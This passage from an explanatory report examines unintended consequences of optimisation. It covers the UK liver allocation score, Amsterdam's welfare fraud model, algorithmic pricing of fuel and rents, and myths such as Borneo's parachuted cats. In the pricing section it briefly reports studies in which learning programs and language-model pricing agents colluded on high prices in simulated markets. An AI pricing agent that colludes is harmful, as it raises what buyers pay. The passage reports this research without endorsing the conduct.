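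The score counts survival only over the first five years, because longer records were not readily available. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, explains how this cap works against the young. Nearly every group has a predicted survival of about 4.5 years after a transplant under the cap, so the ranking depends almost entirely on predicted survival without one. The following example uses invented figures apart from the 4.5 years.

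| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 2.5 | 1 |
| Years with a transplant, first five only | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Score | 2 | 3.5 |
| Years with a transplant, no cap | 30 | 12 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27.5 | 11 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. A patient group pointed out this problem in 2015, before the scheme began.

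The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. Milder illness would justify a longer wait, but it does not seem to fully explain the gap. A joint response by seven patient organisations, published in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), quotes a 2024 modelling study which found that some older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list would still have scored higher than many younger patients with very severe disease.

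One liver specialist exaggerated in telling the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes.

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added liver cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. The patients' chance of a liver offer fell, because the model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. Narayanan and colleagues trace this to separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data sources. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

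In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Their risk of dying on the waiting list or becoming too ill for a transplant was 58% higher (margin of error 22% to 106%) than that of patients with liver disease alone. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant's 2020 paper on updating the score, reports that the scheme's monitoring committee had already raised concerns about cancer patients. The agency did not revise the estimates until October 2022.

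Better data are hard to get because nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the operation. Most people on the waiting list die, leave it or get a liver within two years. In a paper for its advisers, NHS Blood and Transplant found too few deaths after two years for reliable estimates, and it had to use data from elsewhere to test alternatives.

In April 2025, the patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer revision had worked. They also wanted the score to include quality of life. One patient, who received a transplant at 27, had planned suicide after a couple of years on the waiting list.

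An official review that year recommended larger changes, including an appeals process and a score based on need that includes measures of quality of life, according to PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review*. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. The charity also complained that the agency had not made agreed adjustments after more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the cancer critique, would help lead its implementation.

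### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Amsterdam checked its welfare fraud model, "Smart Check", for bias before using it on real decisions. The city wanted the model to predict which welfare applications deserved an investigation, so that it could investigate fewer people and catch more faulty applications. A wrong flag does harm even if the city later pays the benefit, because an investigator can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project, based on the city's code and on tests that the city ran for the journalists.

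The label came from past investigations, in which staff had judged whether an application was worth investigating. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective. The model's 15 inputs did not include gender or ethnic background, but some could still be correlated with them.

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. Wrong flags were almost twice as likely for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one.

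To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the rest they did the reverse. On the same test applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and those the model prompted were barely more likely to find a faulty application than those caseworkers started. In November the city announced that it would shelve the model. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still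 includes the claim that it assesses applications better than staff do.

The model predicted far too many problems because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold for flagging cases would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias reversed.

Even a successful correction would have left a dispute about what counts as fair. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of every 100 people in each of two groups for investigation. It also correctly flags 10 in the first group and 20 in the second, where faulty applications are more common. The share of people wrongly flagged is the same in both groups, but half of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with a third in the second. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of people wrongly flagged.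 Its correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the developers had not tried to protect.

### Comparison with the people who decided before

Defenders of such systems can object that critics compare them with a perfect allocation, when the realistic alternative is a surgeon or caseworker who also makes mistakes. The realistic alternative is the right comparison when deciding whether to use an algorithm at all, and that comparison favors the liver score at first. Before 2018, livers went to regional transplant centres, which chose a patient by estimated need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not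 get worse.

The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The yearly share has since ranged from 6 to 12%. Narayanan and colleagues add that some of the improvement may come from sharing livers nationally, which the country could have done without this score.

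Transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, as opposed to brain-dead donors. PSC Support, which represents patients with a bile duct disease, calls this a lifeline for some of them because doctors can use these livers to help people whom the score disadvantages. This is an advantage of human judgment, though it depends on doctors noticing who has lost out.

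The doctors in the American study noticed much less. Of the patients enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. If the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score had been chosen, 26.9% would have been Black. But these doctors had seen the algorithm's recommendations, so we can't tell from their choices whom they would have picked without it.

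Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than others. During the live pilot the model handled every application, so the city could not compare its fairness with the caseworkers' over the same months. Randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers would have made that comparison possible.

The objection is a poor reason to leave a known error in place. Lower average mortality did not help the cancer patients who missed out on livers, and the score could have been corrected without returning to regional allocation. A national formula also applies the same error in every hospital, and patients had no way to appeal against it.

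### The five questions

1. What was the target? For the American algorithm, accurate predictions of next year's medical costs. For the liver score, the most survival gained within five years. For Amsterdam, fewer investigations that found more faulty applications, with wrong flags spread evenly.
2. Did the optimizer meet it? The American algorithm did. The liver scheme reduced deaths at first. Amsterdam's model equalised wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants in testing but failed in use, so it counts here only as a test of a correction.
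3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? Cost was a poor proxy for illness, five-year survival for years of life gained, and investigators' past judgments for faulty applications. Quality of life on the liver list was untargeted once patients had reported how bad it was. The cancer error fits none of the three well, because the score included cancer and got its effect backwards.
4. How did the harm come to light? Researchers compared the American scores with medical records. Doctors simulated liver patients, and a 31-year-old on the list found an online calculator that showed her how the score treated her age. Amsterdam checked its own pilot.
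5. How large was it? At the American hospital, Black patients at the selection threshold had one more chronic illness than white patients, but nobody has measured how much sicker people became for lack of a place. Cancer patients' 58% higher risk on the liver list is the clearest measure of serious harm, though some of it may reflect the cancer itself. To compare it with the gain, someone would have to estimate how many of these patients a corrected score would have saved, and how many other patients would have died because those livers went to them instead.

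## Pricing algorithms and what buyers paid, 2017 to today

Petrol stations, landlords and online shops now let software set or recommend many of their prices, with the seller's profit as the target. As with the hedging formulas of the 1980s, a rule that suits one firm can have a different effect once its competitors follow it. German petrol stations began using such software widely in 2017. American landlords started in the mid-2000s, but most of the evidence and the lawsuits came after 2017.

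### Why a fast reply discourages price cuts

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road sell 10,000 litres a day between them. Each can charge a margin (the price minus the wholesale cost) of 10 cents or 8 cents a litre. They split the sales evenly if their prices are equal. Otherwise, the cheaper station sells 9,000 litres. The table shows one station's daily profit.

| | Rival's margin is 10 cents | Rival's margin is 8 cents |
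|---|---|---|
| Station's margin is 10 cents | €500 | €100 |
| Station's margin is 8 cents | €720 | €400 |

Both start the day at 10 cents. If one station cuts to 8 cents and the rival's manager matches it 12 hours later, the first station earns at the €720 daily rate for half the day and the €400 rate for the other half. Its total is €560, more than the €500 it would have made by leaving its price alone. If the rival's software matches the cut after one hour, the station earns only €413. In this example a cut pays only if the rival takes more than seven and a half hours to respond. The stations don't need to agree on anything, because matching the cut is the rival's most profitable reply.

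Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, documented that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, even simple algorithms of this kind can raise prices without collusion. In the same economists' later model, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, one fast seller commits to a rule that makes high prices its rival's best choice too. Buyers can then end up worse off than if the two sellers had colluded fully.

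### Shared software and learning algorithms

If competitors use the same pricing software, it can pool their data and recommend the prices that maximise their combined profit. A landlord who raises the rent loses some tenants to the building next door. If that building uses the same software, the rent those tenants pay still counts towards the combined profit, so the software can recommend a higher rent. Lawyers call this arrangement "hub-and-spoke", with the software as the hub.

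Separate learning algorithms can also arrive at high prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple programs compete on price in a simulated market, each learning from the profits its past prices had earned. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and punished rivals that cut theirs, though nobody had programmed them to do either.

Such programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models avoid these obstacles because they can follow instructions in plain words. Experiments by Fish and colleagues (2024) suggested that language models can also collude in simulated markets. But most such experiments have used identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, so *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests agents that differ, as those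 of real competitors would. These simulations show that collusion is possible, but they do not measure how often it happens in real markets.

### German petrol stations

The first large study of real prices used a database of every petrol station in Germany from 2016 to 2018. Since 2013, German stations have had to report each price change immediately so that drivers can find cheap fuel. The same data let a station's software track its rivals' prices.

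In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing. They looked for stations where several measures, such as how often the price moved and how quickly it followed a rival's, changed within four weeks. Most of these changes came in mid-2017, when the software became widely available. Stations that adopt software may also have better managers, which could raise margins anyway, so the researchers relied on the part of adoption that followed from decisions by brands such as Shell rather than by individual stations.

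Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report from the later version of the study that about 20% of stations adopted the software and that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In the published paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report that margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in markets of two or three stations only if all of them adopted. In these small markets, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. Better forecasts of demand or wholesale costs could raise margins without weakening competition, but they should also raise them at stations with no local rival. In the 2021 draft, prices in two-station markets rose by 4 cents a litre when both stations adopted, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

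In the draft, these margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. If speed alone explained the increase, margins should have risen sooner, so the delay suggests that the algorithms had to learn. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. Its main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behavior, so some stations counted as adopters may have changed their pricing for another reason. The researchers also could not tell whether neighboring stations used the same software. They know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company acted anticompetitively.

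### American rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment, using data from many landlords. Its two main programs, YieldStar (including its successor) and LRO, cover about 4.2 million apartments, roughly a tenth of all American rentals. Landlords can reject the recommendations, but managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of them.

Dirk Wakeham, RealPage's chief executive, says the software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions" (The Real Deal, 2025). *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) supports part of this defence. It compares buildings with and without such software in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. In 2009, during the recession, buildings with the software charged about 4% less than similar buildings nearby. From 2015 to 2018 they charged 2 to 3% more. Landlords without the software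 were apparently slower to notice that demand had changed.

The low rents of 2009 are hard to explain by coordination, but the higher rents of the recovery fit both coordination and a response to demand. To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim looked at how many other buildings in a neighborhood used the same program. If the software only helps landlords respond to demand, then as more of them adopt it, rents and occupancy should rise together in a boom and fall together in a slump. If it coordinates them, rents should rise while more apartments stand empty. They found the second pattern. Where YieldStar's share of a neighborhood's apartments was 50 percentage points higher, YieldStar buildings charged about 2% more and had occupancy about two percentage points lower. But differences in local costs could produce the same pattern.

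They therefore estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments, and calculated the rents that would maximise either each landlord's own profit or the combined profit of all landlords using the same program. Before RealPage bought LRO in late 2017, the actual rents charged by each program's customers fitted the combined-profit calculation better than the own-profit one. There was no clear sign of coordination between the two programs' customers. For 2018 and 2019, the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition, perhaps because RealPage had not yet merged the programs.

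Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month, or 1.4%, to the rent of the average apartment priced with the software in 2019. A rough calculation shows why the effect is modest. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,800 and costs the landlord $1,200, so losing a tenant reduces profit by $600. In their model, only 21% of tenants who leave a large apartment building move to another large building. If a fifth of those choose a building that uses the same software, the landlords who use it win back about 4% of lost tenants as a group. Each departure then costs the group 96% as much as it would cost a landlord acting alone, and the most profitable markup rises from $600 to about $625.

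Economists still disagree about how pooling landlords' data affects rents. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026) that sharing information can change prices even when every landlord pursues only its own profit. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies collusion, has argued that a software company should want to recommend competitive prices, because inflated ones would put off new customers. But a company could keep its existing customers by recommending rents that rise as more landlords join. Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the algorithm and cannot say how the coordination arose. One possibility they mention is a program that takes no account of competitors, misestimates demand and so recommends too high a price.

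### The White House estimate

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) gives a much larger estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimates that the software cost renters $70 a month per apartment priced with it, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month comes to about $1.3 billion a year for 4.2 million apartments, although they report $1.5 billion.

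CEA assumed that actual rents already included the effect of coordination and calculated how much they would fall without it. The estimate therefore cannot show that coordination took place. CEA also assumed that landlords would compete without the software, and acknowledged in its appendix that the software should not be blamed if they would have coordinated anyway.

The calculation depends on how tenants respond to higher rents. CEA used a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found that a building that raises its rent by 1% loses 4.79% of its tenants if it acts alone and 1.93% if all buildings do the same. CEA assumed that a program's customers fall between the two figures in proportion to their share of apartments. For a city with an average rent of $1,800 and a fifth of its apartments on one program, this gives about $64 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised their figures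 to about 3% and 1.3%, which would raise the result to about $115. Their own estimate of $25 is more credible because it comes from a detailed model of which apartments tenants treat as substitutes, while CEA's method draws a straight line between two numbers. Both estimates omit landlords without the software, who can also charge more when their competitors do.

### Settlements, rulings and new laws

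In 2022 the news organization ProPublica reported that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that might amount to a cartel, and renters began to sue. The US Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024. RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. According to ProPublica, the proposed terms require RealPage to remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. The ten states that had joined the case by then were not part of the deal. A group of states has asked the court to let their case continue, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

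On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 defendants, according to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Greystar, the largest American landlord, agreed to pay $50 million, and that Greystar and 25 other companies agreed to stop giving RealPage nonpublic data. The settlements cover rents from October 2018 to November 2025. If renters overpaid by $105 million a month throughout that period, as Calder-Wang and Kim's figures imply, the settlements return about 4% of their loss. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) quotes a legal expert as saying that the case does not necessarily settle the issue of algorithmic pricing.

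American courts treat ordinary price-fixing as illegal in itself, but the court in the RealPage case chose the "rule of reason", under which judges weigh a practice's harms against its benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including that the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not left every decision to the algorithm. Other courts have differed on which test to use.

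California and New York passed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have their own, according to Fortune (2025). Shared software is easier for lawmakers to target than separate programs that learn not to undercut each other. If two petrol stations buy such separate programs, they break no law in most countries, because they made no agreement. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before sellers use them. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) want governments to regulate when and how firms set prices, because buyers can lose even without collusion.

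### How much of the loss is a transfer?

Most of what tenants lose when rents rise is a *transfer* to landlords and not a net loss to society, unlike the fish that died when the Aral Sea dried up, which nobody gained.

Suppose landlords own 1,000 apartments and let 950 of them at $1,800 a month. Coordination raises the rent to $1,825, and ten more apartments stand empty. The remaining 940 tenants together pay $23,500 more a month, which goes to the landlords. The ten empty apartments create a net loss of about $6,100 a month, because people would have paid between $1,800 and $1,825 for each, and letting one would have cost its owner $1,200. The net loss would be smaller if those ten people rented from someone else who also made a profit on them.

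The $25 and $70 estimates measure what tenants pay, not this waste. A transfer from tenants to owners can still be a serious harm, especially if the tenants are poorer, but it concerns fairness more than efficiency. The software can also produce a net gain. In 2009 it helped landlords fill apartments that would otherwise have stood empty, which benefited tenants too.

### The five questions

1. What was the target? The seller's profit, or with shared software possibly the combined profit of all its customers.
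2. Did the optimizer meet it? Yes at German petrol stations with competitors, and very probably in American apartment buildings.
3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? The cost to buyers was untargeted, since the software tracks prices closely but counts them only as income. In programs that ignore competitors, the way rivals respond is unmodelled.
4. How did the harm come to light? Economists analysed petrol prices that the government had made stations report, and journalists investigated RealPage.
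5. How large was it? Margins were almost 40% higher in small German petrol markets where every station had adopted. American renters probably paid about $25 a month more per apartment on the software. In the example with 1,000 apartments, tenants lose about $23,600 and landlords gain $17,500, a harm-to-gain ratio of 1.35. For coordination alone the ratio is always above 1 when higher prices reduce sales, because buyers lose everything that sellers gain and the waste as well. Counting the benefits of faster responses to demand would lower it.

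## False stories and selective lists of unintended consequences

Economists could estimate what rent-setting software cost tenants because they had years of data on rents and empty apartments. Some of the most popular stories about unintended consequences rest on far less evidence. Teachers and policy writers repeat them anyway, and the stories influence how often and in what way people expect interventions to go wrong.

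### The parachuted cats of Borneo

*Parachuting Cats into Borneo*, a University of Arizona class handout, tells the best-known story. In its version, the World Health Organization (WHO) sprayed DDT in Borneo in the early 1950s to stop malaria. The DDT also killed a wasp that had kept thatch-eating caterpillars in check, and roofs fell in. Geckos ate poisoned insects, cats ate the geckos and died, and rats multiplied until typhus and plague threatened the people. WHO then had to parachute 14,000 live cats onto the island.

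The documented event is a single supply flight to Bario, a highland village in Sarawak, then a British colony on Borneo. In early 1960 rats were eating Bario's rice. *It's a Cat's Life* (Ho, 2024) uses newspapers of the time to show that Kuching, the colony's capital, appealed for at least 30 cats and found 23. The Royal Air Force dropped them from 400 feet with 7,000 pounds of supplies. *The Truth About the Flying Cats and the Cartons of Stout* draws on the flight record, which Holford obtained from the British defence ministry. The record dates the flight to 13 March and lists "over 20 cats", vegetable seeds, and four cartons of stout for a recuperating chieftain. At 23 cats a flight, dropping 14,000 cats would have taken more than 600 flights.

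The figure of 14,000 cats was in print by 2000, in a report on biotechnology policy in South Africa that the Arizona handout quotes. Harvard College's *Parachuting Cats Into Borneo* (2002), a simplified teaching text, describes the same chain of events in nearly the same words but gives no number. Another version, on oook.info, has "hundreds of cats". Holford wonders whether 14,000 was originally the height of the drop, but the newspapers gave that as 400 feet. The toxicologists Willhite and Dourson (2021), in *A true story of chemical risk and benefits*, quote the flight record accurately but still include the geckos and the risk of plague, although the 1960 reports that Ho and Holford quote mention only damage to crops and food.

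The claim about the roofs has better evidence than the claim about the geckos. *Deterioration of thatch roofs by moth larvae after house spraying* (Cheng, 1963), a note in WHO's own bulletin, described such damage in North Borneo, the colony next to Sarawak.

Spraying probably did kill cats too. Borneo History's *Sarawak Cat Drop*, a 2014 newspaper column, cites a 1959 WHO field report which says that rats were causing more trouble than normal, partly because of the malaria spraying, "which accidentally killed many cats". The quotation is second-hand, but the report predates the flight, so it was not written to explain the parachutes. *Parachuting cats and crushed eggs* (O'Shaughnessy, 2008), a history of the dispute over DDT, says more cautiously that spraying "allegedly" poisoned cats.

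It is less clear which insecticide killed the cats and how. According to the column, they died after a second spraying, meant for the caterpillars, with something more toxic. A school handout, the State of Maine's *Raining Cats*, attributes the deaths to dieldrin instead of DDT. The column also reports that the cats licked the insecticide off their paws, in which case the geckos may have played no part in their deaths. Similar deaths happened elsewhere. According to Forces News' *Op Cat Drop*, people in Oaxaca, Mexico, called the DDT sprayers "los matagatos", the cat killers, in the 1970s.

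Forces News also connects Borneo with a 1962 New York Times sentence about DDT, cats and rats. But that sentence is about Communist agitation in "the central lowlands", and its author, Homer Bigart, was reporting from South Vietnam at the time. Stories from several countries have probably merged.

Whether or not spraying killed Bario's cats, rats can overrun a remote settlement for reasons unrelated to insecticide. In 1953 the Royal Air Force delivered a cat to a fort in Malaya where rats were eating the rations. In 1965 Australian soldiers in Sarawak received five cats by air, and the rats killed all of them.

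### Bounties on cobras and rats

In another standard story, the British government in Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding them for the money. When officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, which left the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the story in his book *Der Kobra-Effekt* (2001), and economists now use "cobra effect" for any incentive that makes a problem worse.

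Nobody has produced a good record of these events. The colonial government did pay rewards for dead snakes in the nineteenth century, so the beginning of the story is believable. But it also published yearly figures on snakes killed and rewards paid, and a bounty that failed so badly in a major city should have left complaints, accounts or an order to end it. The lack of such documents is a good reason not to use the story as evidence, though it doesn't prove the story false.

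A similar scheme in Hanoi did leave records, which the historian Michael Vann found in French colonial archives and described in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). Rats thrived in the sewers the French had built under the European part of the city. In 1902, worried about plague, the administration paid hunters to go into the sewers, and on the busiest day they killed more than 20,000 rats. It then offered the public one cent for each rat's tail. Officials soon noticed live rats without tails. A hunter who cut off a rat's tail and let it go could expect it to breed. Officials also found people raising rats on the edge of the city, and they ended the bounty.

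Tails were a poor proxy for dead rats. Vann's evidence shows clearly that people cheated, but it doesn't show that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than it would otherwise have had. The cobra story includes that stronger claim, and supporting it would require a count of the animals before and after.

### China's sparrow campaign

In 1958 the Chinese government began a campaign against rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. It included sparrows because they eat grain. People tore down nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they fell from exhaustion. But sparrows also eat insects, and Chinese scientists warned that killing the birds would help crop pests. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs. By then China was in a famine that killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people.

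Frank, the economist who studied America's bats and India's vultures, tested the connection with four colleagues in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). They modelled how well each county suited sparrows and compared changes in harvests across counties after the campaign. Where suitability was one standard deviation higher, rice harvests fell by an additional 5.3% and wheat harvests by 8.7%. Mortality was 9.6% higher in counties well suited to sparrows, partly because the state kept collecting grain from those counties. Frank and his colleagues attribute nearly a fifth of the national crop loss and about two million deaths to the loss of the sparrows.

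If the sparrow campaign caused two million deaths, they would be between 4% and 13% of the famine's total. The popular claim that killing sparrows caused the famine is therefore greatly exaggerated, although the campaign may have been one of the deadliest interventions for people ever directed at an animal.

The estimate of deaths is less certain than the estimates for crops. The Great Leap Forward, which forced farmers into communes and sent many of them to make steel, began in the same year. Sparrows do well in grain-growing areas, and the economists Meng, Qian and Yared found in 2015 that famine deaths were higher in places that produced more food per person, because the state set its grain quotas too rigidly. Those places might have suffered more than others even if no sparrows had been killed. The crop figures avoid that problem because the state took its quotas after the harvest, but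 they could still reflect differences in how many farmers each county lost to steelmaking.

### Why a list of disasters gives no rate

Suppose a writer lists ten interventions that did serious harm. If these were the only such cases among 100 interventions, the rate of serious harm would be 10%, and among 10,000 it would be 0.1%. The list would look the same either way, but a government should be far more reluctant to intervene if the rate is 10%.

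The number of cases on the list equals the number of interventions, times the share that did serious harm, times the share of those harms that somebody noticed and wrote about. Counting all the interventions gives the first of these numbers but not the last. If people noticed and wrote about only one serious harm in 20, the ten cases out of 10,000 would represent 200 harms, or 2% of the interventions.

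The value of *d* also depends on the kind of harm. A bounty that produces more rats makes a good story because the outcome is ironic and has one obvious cause. A slight rise in a common illness over 20 years is hard to notice and harder to trace to a cause. Suppose 1,000 interventions lead to ten ironic disasters and 90 slow harms, and people write about half of the disasters but only two of the slow harms. The disasters make up 10% of the harms but 71% of the list. Someone who learned from the list would watch for ironic disasters and miss the slow harms, which are more common.

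People rarely mention harmless interventions, because there is little to say about a rule that worked and had no other effects. To estimate *h*, researchers need a set of interventions that were not chosen because they caused harm.

Hindsight creates a different problem, because a harm that has already happened looks easy to predict. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war ended, but gave different people different endings. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely, given the facts, than people who had been told none.

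The story of the Borneo cats can lead readers to make the same mistake. If a chain has five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 3% chance of happening. In 1955 a malaria officer would have faced many such chains, involving everything that lived in or near a house, with no sign of which one would matter, although there seems to be only one chain to someone who already knows that the cats died.

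A warning written before the harm occurred is better evidence that it was foreseeable. Ginsburg warned in the 1940s that DDT poisoned fish, and a patient group objected to the British liver score three years before it came into use. But many warnings prove wrong, and hardly anyone collects those. An official who had acted on every warning as credible as Ginsburg's might have stopped several useful programs for each harmful one.

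### Harms that evaluations don't look for

Lists of disasters can make harm seem more common than it is, but evaluations of individual interventions tend to understate it, because evaluators usually measure only what the intervention was meant to change. A trial of diclofenac in cattle would have measured how quickly the animals recovered, and nobody running it would have had a reason to examine vultures.

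Allen-Scott, Hatfield and McIntyre (2014) searched for research on unintended harm from public health interventions, and only 26 of the 2,490 articles they screened met their criteria. That is about 1% of articles, not of interventions, so it doesn't show that harm is rare. They classified the harms as physical, psychosocial, economic, cultural or environmental. The contributing factors included weak evidence, too little community involvement, and rich countries imposing programs on poorer ones. Another was that efforts to prevent one extreme can push people towards the opposite, as when a campaign against obesity encourages some teenagers to starve themselves.

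Stratil and colleagues (2024) go further and write that most public health interventions have adverse or other unintended consequences, which people rarely examine systematically. "Most" is plausible if it includes small effects and welcome ones, but it is a judgment rather than a count. Their framework, CONSEQUENT, is meant to help planners and evaluators think through possible effects on areas such as equity, the economy and the environment. Such a checklist can remind a planner to ask about wildlife, but it would not have revealed that diclofenac destroys vultures' kidneys, which researchers had to discover by examining dead birds.

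Small studies can miss a harm even when researchers look for it. If a harm affects a share *p* of people, a study of *n* people will include no cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the harm affects 1% of people, a study of 100 has a 37% chance of including no cases. A study needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single case proves little if the illness has other causes. When an evaluation of 100 people reports no serious side effects, the true rate could easily be 1%, which would be 10,000 people in a program that reached a million.

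Journals can hide harm as well, as they did when several of them rejected Hampton's trial of lorcainide.

### Merton's causes and Hirschman's warning

Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, is more careful than many of the lists that came after it. It gives five reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions: ignorance, error, immediate interests, basic values and self-defeating predictions. Basic values can have this effect because people who act out of duty may not consider what will follow. Merton's example is the Protestant ethic of hard work and plain living, which produced wealth that later undermined the plain living. His example of a self-defeating prediction is Marx's forecast that wealth would become ever more concentrated while workers grew poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process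 Marx had described.

Merton thought some ignorance was excusable, because finding out what an action will do takes time and effort, and at some point it makes sense to stop investigating and act. He also warned of two difficulties in studying unintended consequences. It is hard to establish that an action caused what followed, as the dispute over Bario's rats shows. It is also hard to know what people originally intended, because they may revise their account afterwards, like Merton's example of a rider who is thrown from his horse and declares that he was simply dismounting.

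He also pointed out that an unanticipated consequence isn't necessarily bad. Harm can also be foreseen, as when Soviet planners forecast that the Aral Sea would shrink. Calling its loss an "unintended consequence" makes the decision sound more innocent than it was.

The economist Albert Hirschman was more worried about how people use such stories. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of arguments against reform, from the French Revolution to the modern welfare state, and found three recurring claims. *Perversity* is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, *futility* that it will change nothing, and *jeopardy* that it will endanger something people already have. Opponents of England's Poor Laws, for example, argued that helping the poor made them idle and so created more poverty, and critics of American welfare argued much the same in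 the 1980s.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist, but he argued that people claim them far more often than they occur, and that a side effect usually cancels only part of the benefit. A safety rule that prevents 100 deaths and causes 30 has a serious side effect, but it would be perverse only if it caused more than 100.

By this standard, only some of the well-documented cases are perverse. Certain insecticides increased the numbers of the planthoppers they were supposed to kill, two heart drugs raised the death rate they were supposed to lower, and subsidies for drip irrigation increased the water lost from a river basin. In most of the others, the optimizer met its target but harmed something else, which is closer to jeopardy. Soviet irrigation, for example, produced more cotton but destroyed a fishery. The distinction matters because a perverse intervention should be stopped,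 while one that does both good and harm requires comparing the two.

Hirschman noticed that reformers also have a stock argument, that failing to act will bring disaster. Both kinds of argument apply to DDT. O'Shaughnessy writes that the story of the parachuted cats influenced the decision to ban DDT spraying. But ending a program is also an intervention, and malaria deaths rose when South Africa replaced DDT with other chemicals.

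## How large the harm was compared with the gain

Hirschman claimed that a side effect usually cancels only part of a benefit. Testing this requires estimating the ratio of harm to gain. Most of the historical cases lack such an estimate because researchers measured only one of the two.

### How to estimate the ratio

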